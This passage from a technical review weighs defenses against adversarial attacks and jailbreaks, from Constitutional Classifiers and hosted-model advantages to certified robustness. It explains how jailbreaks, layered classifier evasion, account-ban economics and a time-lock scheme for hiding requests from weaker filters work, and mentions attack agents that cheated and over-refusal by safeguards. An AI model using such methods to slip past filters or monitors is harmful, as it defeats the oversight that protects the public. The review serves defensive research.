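Adversarial training and Constitutional Classifiers both train on attacks and update them as the defense changes. Adversarial training does this at every step, while Anthropic does it more slowly for Constitutional Classifiers, by training on automatically written attacks and redesigning the system when testers find a weakness. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, the two models trained on prompt injections prepared in advance, failed almost completely against adaptive attacks.

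A defense trained on constantly updated attacks can still fail if those attacks are all of one kind. R2D2, trained on constantly updated GCG prompts, remained vulnerable to PAIR. For images, PGD approximates the worst change within the perturbation budget, so a network that resists it usually resists other attacks within that budget. GCG, by contrast, covers only a small part of what a person could type.

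Both defenses also have a narrow scope. An adversarially trained network is meant to resist input changes of a stated size, and Constitutional Classifiers are meant to block a few kinds of dangerous knowledge. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 after withdrawing it, the company listed the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. A narrow scope makes it easier to block attacks without refusing many ordinary requests, but it leaves everything else to weaker safeguards.

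Constitutional Classifiers have another advantage, which is that their layers tend to fail on different inputs. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from their first reward program:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
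|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about which attempts were harmful than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

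An adaptive attacker can still search for an input that defeats every layer at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with image classifiers and their detectors. But the attacker also needs a useful answer, and disguising a request or reply can make the model less competent. Two attacks of the kind that beat the first generation of classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Given this gap between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues warn that others could preserve more of the model's ability.

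These classifiers also face weaker attackers than image defenses do in a white-box test. Users of Claude can't see its weights or compute gradients through the probe, and Anthropic can update the classifiers or investigate suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch such filters off. White-box attackers also got past JBShield by manipulating the model's internal activity, although Anthropic argues that this is harder to manipulate than a model's replies. The probe's good results therefore apply to a hosted model and may not carry over to one with public weights.

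## Whether attack is easier than defense in safety training

Attackers beat nearly every defense in the published audits, and AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they examined. These results suggest that attack is easier than defense and that safety training will keep losing, but the usual argument for that conclusion applies much better to a defense described in a paper than to a model that a company runs on its own servers. The argument has four premises, all partly true: the attacker moves last, one success is enough, a successful attack proves that a defense is broken but no test can prove that a defense is secure, and training on known attacks does not cover new ones.

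### The attacker moves last

Developers choose a defense first, and attackers then look for something that beats it. This order can decide the outcome even if the two sides are otherwise equal. Suppose there are two possible filters and two possible attacks, and each filter stops only one of the attacks. Whichever side chooses second always wins. More generally, if V(d, a) is the harm that attack a causes against defense d, then

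min over d of [ max over a of V(d, a) ] ≥ max over a of [ min over d of V(d, a) ].

The left side is the harm when the attacker responds to the defense, and the right side is the harm when the defender responds to the attack. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

A company that hosts its own model can also respond to attacks. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave says that retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but retraining a separate filter is cheap, so a company can block a jailbreak soon after finding it. He compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. An attacker may be able to use one unnoticed for some time, but heavy use attracts attention. The attacker still has the advantage until the company notices, and that is enough time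 if the harm takes only one conversation.

### One success is enough

An attacker can keep trying and needs only one attack that works, so a defender has to stop them all. How much this helps the attacker depends on their goal. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a single wrong label. Someone planning a cyberattack needs many useful answers, and the safeguards may stop any of them. If the attacker needs 20 replies and each has an independent 90% chance of getting through, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

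Real replies are not independent, because a universal jailbreak that works on one question will probably work on the next, and an attacker can repeat a blocked question unless the company bans the account. Some attackers also need very little. Gleave thinks researchers may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, because a narrow one could reveal the key step in making a weapon or extract one private email from an assistant. The premise is therefore strongest for leaked secrets and prompt injections, and weakest for long projects.

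### A break proves itself

One working attack disproves the claim that a defense stops all attacks, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. For image classifiers, a program can check whether an attack worked by measuring how much it changed each image and counting how many images the model mislabeled.

Attack and defense differ here in what people can prove, not in how hard they are. A defense may be sound even if nobody can prove it. Cryptographers rely on many ciphers without a proof of security. In a joint statement about weaknesses their researchers had found in widely used cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe the usual standard: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." That standard can also fail, since the weaknesses had been there all along.

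With language models, people may even dispute whether an attack succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attack can fool both the target and the judge that grades its output, so a tester may record a successful attack as a failure. A defense can also get a perfect score by using the tester's judge as its own filter.

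### Known attacks do not cover new ones

Safety training relies on examples, and attackers can invent new ones. For image models, PGD can generate near-worst-case attacks throughout training. Rando and colleagues argue that language-model developers lack a comparable search method. Many of the best jailbreaks use personas, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to optimize automatically. Attempts to train models against prompt injection have therefore relied mainly on known attacks.

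But a defense does not have to see every attack in advance. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD lost less than two percentage points of accuracy under attack when AutoAttack replaced their twenty-step test. For language models, a defense can target harmful content instead of the jailbreak. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Circuit Breakers targeted harmful content and failed, while Constitutional Classifiers, which also check replies, have done much better. So this premise is a serious warning about training on a fixed list of attacks, but it does not rule out defenses that generalize.

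### What a company can do after release

A company that hosts its model has several advantages that a defense in a paper lacks. All of them disappear when attackers can download the weights and run the model themselves.

| Advantage | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret details | Attackers have to infer the design from refusals | Attackers can inspect the weights |
| Filters and monitoring | The company can check every request and reply | Attackers can leave the filters out |
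| Patching | The company can block a jailbreak for all users | Old copies stay vulnerable |
| Account bans | Attackers lose accounts and have to replace them | There are no accounts |
| Prices and rate limits | Each attempt costs money and leaves a record | Attempts are private and limited only by hardware |

Bans and prices work by making each success more expensive. Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and gets the account banned with probability b, and a replacement account costs D. The expected cost of one success is then

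(c + b·D) / p.

In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs 10 cents and one in a thousand succeeds, a success costs the attacker $100 on average. If one attempt in ten also leads to a ban and a new account costs $50, the average rises to $5,100. Most of that increase disappears if replacement accounts are cheap. Gleave says that Anthropic has stopped people in China from creating accounts, but that everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without requiring proof of identity.

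Monitoring is also easier because current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Gleave finds it much easier to jailbreak a model than to stop it from mentioning the harmful plan in that reasoning. If he could have only one layer of defense, he would make the model reason and have a second system read the transcript.

Secrecy is the defender's least dependable advantage, because an attacker can learn a lot by watching which requests fail and whether the model or a filter stopped them. Rando and colleagues add that in other areas of security, keeping researchers from studying a system has led to serious breaches.

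According to Gleave, FAR.AI needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the leading closed models but has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model. He thinks open-weight developers could adopt better refusal training, so part of that gap reflects effort. But anyone who has a model's weights can train it further to remove its refusals. Gleave's preferred short-term measure for open-weight models is therefore to leave dangerous material, such as papers on making anthrax, out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

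### How research habits affect the record

Some of the apparent asymmetry comes from how researchers work. Many of the broken defenses had passed only weak tests run by their inventors. These failures show that those defenses were bad and the tests inadequate, but not that a good defense is impossible. Most of the defenses also came from a small team that published once and moved on, whereas a company can keep repairing its safeguards for years.

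Attack papers also favor certain results, because researchers have little reason to publish an attack that breaks only one defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that the field doesn't usually regard such an attack as a research contribution, so published audits tend to break eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once.

No one re-examines most defenses. To build a benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that might propose defenses for image classifiers. They narrowed these to 211 distinct defenses with public code, but got the code running for only 46 papers. They count just over thirty published defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Whether the others work is unknown, so the lack of a reported failure is not a reason to trust them.

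Attack is easier than defense even when testing is strong, because stopping every attack is extremely hard. After a decade of work on a precisely defined problem, with strong public attacks to test against, the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on more than a quarter of attacked images. AISI also broke safeguards built by well-funded companies. But the sudden drops from near-perfect scores to almost zero are due much more to poor testing.

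### Theory: robust learning can need more data

Three theoretical results are relevant to whether defense is inherently harder than attack. Each holds under stated assumptions, and none measures how much work a real attack takes.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of very noisy random points in d dimensions, with opposite averages. For suitable noise levels, a single labeled example is enough to classify new points accurately, however large d is. But if an attacker can change every coordinate by a fixed amount, accurate classification requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, whatever the learning method.

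For example, let d be 10,000, let the two class averages be +1 and −1 in every coordinate, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 4. A classifier that uses one example as its weights gives a new point from the same class an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so it almost never errs. But the weights are mostly noise. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 16,000, which reverses the answer. Averaging 16 examples removes much of the noise from the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800, which is too little to reverse the answer.

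The result assumes labeled examples and this simple kind of data. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that unlabeled examples can close the gap in the same setting, and used extra unlabeled photographs to train a more robust CIFAR-10 network. The current record, which used 300 million synthetic images, is also consistent with extra data improving robustness. For images, then, developers can partly close the gap by adding such data. The theory does not apply directly to jailbreaks, which have no fixed limit on how much an attacker can change the input and no single correct label.

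### Theory: a rare behavior can return

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) address language models in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which has a small weight α. A prompt made of sentences typical of the bad part acts as evidence that the bad part is "speaking", and the model continues accordingly. If each sentence is on average e^β times as likely under the bad part, the odds in its favor after n sentences are about

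[ α / (1 − α) ] · e^(βn).

Suppose training has reduced α to one in a million and each sentence of the prompt doubles the odds of the bad part. Twenty sentences bring the odds to about even, and 27 raise the bad part's share above 99%. Reducing α to one in a billion adds only about ten sentences. Training that makes a behavior rarer without removing it therefore gives limited protection against long prompts.

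The proof assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable and that the model accepts a long enough prompt. Longer context windows have since made the second assumption easier to meet. Gleave says that filling a prompt with many examples can take a model outside the conditions its safety training covered, and that covering all those conditions gets exponentially harder as prompts grow. But the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, so an attacker still has to find it and get it past any filters. The theorem also doesn't apply to behaviors with zero probability, and removing dangerous training data is meant to bring the probability of dangerous behaviors close to zero.

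### Theory: some models can hide requests from weaker filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that are weaker than the model they guard. The team includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can solve quickly but which takes anyone else a set amount of computation. The classic version asks for

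r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two secret primes.

Without the primes, the best known method is to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder after division by n each time. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ gives the same answer, 16. For numbers of realistic size, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

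The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The result looks like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices as it goes. The attacker uses the encrypted bits for these choices, so the text looks like any other innocent prompt.
3. The filter has too little computing time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one.
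4. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model and that the filter can't look inside the model. It also concerns a model built to decode such messages. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking flaws have mattered before, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their stronger theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but they require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key and hold the matching secret key.

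Another theorem shows that there is a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can separate the model's harmful replies from its safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This matters when harm is hard to recognize, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues note that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognize. Weapon instructions are usually closer to the easy case, unless the model disguises them.

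These results therefore don't rule out the systems companies use. Anthropic's linear probe uses the model's internal activity, which the theorem's prompt filter cannot access, and its exchange classifier checks the reply as well as the prompt. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that a small outside filter can make any untrusted model safe.

Recent advances in cryptography could affect the first assumption, because anyone who factors n can use the shortcut. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit number of this type, but that 2,048-bit numbers are still out of reach for ordinary computers. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they announced weaknesses in December 2026, so those weaknesses may or may not affect such puzzles. The companies did say that the new US post-quantum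 standards were unaffected. Ball and colleagues mention alternative puzzles based on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind several of those standards, so the theorem does not depend on factoring alone. If every known puzzle failed, this proof would lose its support, but that would not make weak filters safe.

### Whether the image record carries over

The most direct lesson from research on image models is that testing defenses with fixed attacks overstates their robustness, and this has held for language models too. It is less clear that the chances of building a good defense are the same for both.

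Rando and colleagues think problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They cite vague goals, unlimited prompts and unreliable judges. Companies also update closed models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Some attackers can change the model's weights, so an evaluator has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. Ten years of work on small changes to images produced little progress, and Rando and colleagues warn that another decade could pass the same way.

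They consider the opposing view that jailbreaks are simpler to defend against in one respect. A language model can refuse in every context to explain how to build a bomb, while an image classifier must never call a cat guacamole but must still recognize real guacamole. They again answer that harmful knowledge has many forms, but the difference still helps a defender because a language model can decline a borderline request, whereas an image classifier normally has to give an answer.

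Gleave argued for much of a decade that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it, "with the right technologies", when someone wants detailed help with a harmful task over many exchanges. An attacker can flip an image label by causing one small error, but getting help with a harmful project requires the model to understand the aim and cooperate for thousands of words without triggering any safeguard. Companies can also combine several layers of defense and refuse requests that are only close to dangerous ones.

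Tests by his group, FAR.AI, support part of this view. The group tried about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques on four leading closed models, counting a jailbreak as universal if it drew detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in a domain. None worked universally on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds did on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300 each. Gemini and Grok resisted requests about biological weapons much better than those about chemical or nuclear ones, which suggests that their developers could have protected the other areas better.

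However, the test left out adaptive attacks, so it only shows what deters people who reuse known methods. For a determined expert, the evidence is Gleave's estimate that an attack would take weeks, which doesn't guarantee that it would fail. His argument also depends on the layers of defense failing independently. He warns that adding probes may make failures coincide, because probes read the same internal activity that drives the model. Cunningham and colleagues' results with probes suggest otherwise, but attacks aimed at both a probe and a classifier might change that.

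A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaks cut accuracy on mathematics questions by up to 92%, and a later Anthropic study that found almost no loss in newer models. He advises developers not to rely on this effect.

Gleave's optimism doesn't extend to tasks with both good and bad uses. Malicious code that hides inside an operating system resembles an ordinary hardware driver, so a filter can't block one without hampering the other. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help. Wide safety margins also affect harmless requests. When he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to another model.

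Gleave disagrees with Rando and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Rando and colleagues ask whether researchers can solve and measure the worst case, and current safeguards still fail that standard. Gleave asks whether a company can make serious misuse too slow and costly for most attackers, which now looks achievable for a few recognizable harms on hosted models. Attackers still have the easier task when the misuse is hacking or the model's weights are public.

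### AI agents that break defenses

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do the auditors' work. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than the permitted amount. The benchmark has 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

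Carlini and colleagues had the agents follow the steps a human would take: run the defended model, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend it to PGD. The agent that did best on the published defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defenses (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but fewer published defenses, so success on tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real research code.

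Half of the best agent's 40 failures came at the first step, because it couldn't get the defended model to run in the required form. It failed to obtain gradients for another nine defenses. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library. When a defense masked its gradients, the agents often failed to notice or fix the problem. One agent made a step differentiable by inventing a gradient that added up the pixel values, which was useless for finding an attack.

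Those models date from early 2025, and messy code is a temporary obstacle. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so even the most expensive agent could attempt all 75 defenses for about $280. The later agents in *Claudini* designed new attack algorithms, though a person could step in if the agents got stuck or cheated.

Automation should help whoever has a clear score to optimize, and attackers usually have one. It also reduces the need for scarce experts, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is much less of a barrier if an agent can break it overnight. Refusing to help such agents would not keep attackers from using them, since one of the two best agents in *Claudini* ran on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model.

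Defenders can run the same agents before release, with full access to the model and no risk of a ban, and turn each successful attack into training data or a new filter. OpenAI already trains models against automated attackers. Outside attackers have to pay for queries and avoid detection, so automation could favor a company that hosts its model, tests early and patches quickly. Once weights are public, attackers gain the advantage, because their methods keep improving while downloaded copies stay the same.

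## What a mathematical certificate of robustness proves

A certificate guarantees mathematically that no change within a specified set can alter the model's prediction for a particular image. This includes changes that no existing attack would find. Without a certificate, a harmful change may still exist within the perturbation budget even when every known attack fails.

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be confidently wrong about an image and about everything near it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with a certificate of the required size.

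Testing gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
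|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| Training for certification | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The true robust accuracy of the second network must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%. The first network is probably more robust, but the only evidence is failed attacks. A verification program given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the ten images it was tested on.

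Checking exactly whether any allowed change to an image alters a network's output is NP-complete for common designs, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical methods are usually conservative. They may fail to certify a safe image, but they should never certify an unsafe one.

### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes, layer by layer, the range of every number inside the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no allowed change to the image can alter the network's answer.

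The interval method often computes ranges that are too wide. Suppose a pixel value x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes 2x, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes x. The correct label's lead is 2x − x − 0.3, which simplifies to x − 0.3. This is always at least 0.1, so the answer is safe. But the interval method combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second and gets 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. That would require x to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. The method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, so it issues no certificate. The excess width grows as a network gets deeper.

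Researchers reduce the problem by training networks whose intervals stay narrow. The second network in the table learned to give the same answers on attacked images that the first network gave on the originals. Its loss also included the worst case the intervals allowed. A slower program with tighter bounds then certified the trained network. Training with tighter bounds tends to work less well, apparently because they make the loss harder to optimize.

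A related method limits how fast a network's scores can change. If moving an image by a distance d can never change the scores by more than L·d, the network has a Lipschitz constant of L. For straight-line distance, the certified radius is the top label's lead over the runner-up divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, but a normally trained network has a constant so large, or so poorly known, that the radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1.

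### Randomized smoothing

These methods analyze the network itself, which was impractical for large networks in 2019. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treated the classifier as a black box and certified the result of a vote. Others had already proposed the method, but with weaker guarantees. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on images with added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ.
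2. For a new image, make 100 noisy copies and note the classifier's most common label.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the classifier gives that label.
4. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

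where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This is the two-class form, which treats all other labels as a single rival.

An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The certificate has to hold for any classifier that gives the label with probability p, however it behaves elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst such classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The label's probability then falls from p to

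Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is less than R. Because a classifier with exactly this boundary is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A change of length 0.32 leaves the label with at least 74% of the vote, and at length 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

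The radius limits straight-line distance, so the attacker can concentrate the change or spread it out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by only

0.64 / √3,072 ≈ 0.0116, or about 2.9/255.

The same certificate covers a change of 0.64 to a single number, which is most of the way from black to full brightness. But changing every number by 8/255, the usual per-pixel limit, gives a total distance of 1.74, well beyond what the certificate covers. Covering that distance with σ = 0.5 would require p to be about 0.99975, so at most about one noisy copy in 4,000 could get a different label.

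### The price of the guarantee

A smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, which allows an average of up to ten wrong certificates across 10,000 images. Sampling more noisy copies of an image increases the largest radius that can be certified, but slowly. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

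On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. A service that needs only a prediction, not a certificate, can vote over fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images. The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, so an attacker who stays within the radius may still bring the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain more often.

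Noise also hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. Raising σ to 1 allowed certificates at a radius of 3 for only 12% of images and lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%.

Later work improved these results by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove most of the noise before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also sets the noise level separately for each image. A second smoothed model picks the level and certifies that it would pick the same one for every nearby image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method that also varied the noise. Its accuracy without an attack was lower, at 70.5% compared with 76.5%.

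The table gives recent results for several kinds of certificate. The pixel-budget figures come from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma. The figures for LipNeXt, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's *LipNeXt* (2026). The smoothing results for CIFAR-10 come from Sun and colleagues, and those for ImageNet come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

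| Method | Images | Changes covered | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Trained with interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, Lipschitz constant of 1 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
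| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | Distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | Distance 1 | 79% | 64% |

Smoothing does far better than LipNeXt on ImageNet, but its certificates hold only with high probability, while LipNeXt's have no sampling error. LipNeXt's ImageNet results were still improving at two billion parameters, so larger models may narrow the gap.

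At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%. The best adversarially trained network has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, but nobody has proved that a better attack won't lower this. That network is also much larger and was trained on far more data, so the gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. In the comparison of two seven-layer networks, the one trained for certification was about 20 points less accurate on ordinary images and 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

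### How certified systems still fail

A certificate covers only a specified set of changes to an image, and an attacker can make a change outside that set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy for changes within a straight-line distance of 36/255. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an attack that could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 moves the image about 12 times as far as the certificates cover, so the attack did not contradict any of them. Both changes may still look negligible to a person.

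An attacker can also obtain a certificate for an altered image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack, a variant of PGD that sets no fixed limit on the size of the change but penalizes rough textures and shifts in color, so the result looks like the same picture under slightly different light. To fool a smoothed classifier, the attack averages its loss over 400 noisy copies of the image and searches for a version whose noisy copies receive the same wrong label.

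The less restricted version of this attack succeeded on every image the classifier gave an answer for. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for ordinary images. On ImageNet, where Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels, the altered images had smaller radii than ordinary images at the two higher noise levels.

Each of these certificates is true, because every image within the certified radius of the altered one gets the same wrong label. But a large radius is not evidence that nobody has tampered with the image. A deployed system can certify only the image it receives. If an attacker moved that image farther than its certified radius, the certificate does not establish how the system would label the original.

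Certificates can help an attacker, because a certified radius shows where searching for an adversarial example would be useless. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. A service that publishes its radii may therefore make small adversarial changes easier to find, although none can fall inside a valid radius.

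Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. If rounding makes the calculated radius slightly larger than the true distance to the decision boundary, a change within that radius can still alter the model's answer. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) built attacks that find such changes, some exploiting errors as small as 10⁻¹³. They propose using interval arithmetic, which computes a range that must contain the exact result, so that the program can report a radius that holds despite rounding.

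A computer-checked proof does not remove this problem by itself. Sun and colleagues checked all their theorems in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but the check covers the mathematics, not the rounding in the program that calculates a radius.

### Certificates for language models

Bounding a language model directly is difficult because attention, the operation that relates different parts of a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most language models are transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of none with certificates as large as those of other image networks. The main certified defenses against jailbreaks therefore add a filter or a voting step around the model.

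*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request, and an attacker appends a suffix of up to 20 tokens. One of the shortened versions is the harmful request alone. The filter flags that version, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt whatever the suffix contains.

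The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained on examples from the same collection of requests. With deletions of up to 20 tokens from the end, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts and the classifier version let through 98%.

Covering more kinds of attack requires many more checks:

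| What the attacker may add | What the defense deletes | Checks for a 100-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix | Tokens from the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | About 2,000 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | More than 10²⁰ |

Each extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 2,000 checks about 86%. In practice, errors on overlapping texts are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained their small classifier on shortened safe prompts to reduce false alarms. Even so, a filter has to be very accurate to be usable this way.

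SmoothLLM, which randomly alters copies of a prompt, comes with a different kind of guarantee. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies fail is

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

With 11 copies and α = 0.8, the defense holds about 98.8% of the time. But α depends on an assumption about the attack. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the original proof requires the adversarial suffix to be "k-unstable", meaning it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change.

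*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the certificate's assumption, that changing enough characters in an attack prompt always makes it fail, rarely holds. The success rates of GCG and PAIR fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper makes the weaker assumption that such changes make the attack fail with at least a stated probability, which it estimates from known attacks. This is more realistic, but it brings back the weakness of ordinary testing, because the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who finds a prompt that better withstands the changes.

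*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to a limited number of token changes anywhere in the user-controlled part of the prompt. The defense repeatedly deletes random tokens from that part and relies on the combined result.

Suppose the user's part of a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20 of them at random. Suppose also that 90% of the copies of a harmful request lead to a refusal. One changed token appears in 20% of the copies, so at least 70% still lead to a refusal. Two changed tokens affect 36% and leave at least 54%. Three affect 49% and could leave only 41%, so a majority for refusal is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee therefore covers up to two changed tokens, while a standard GCG suffix has 20.

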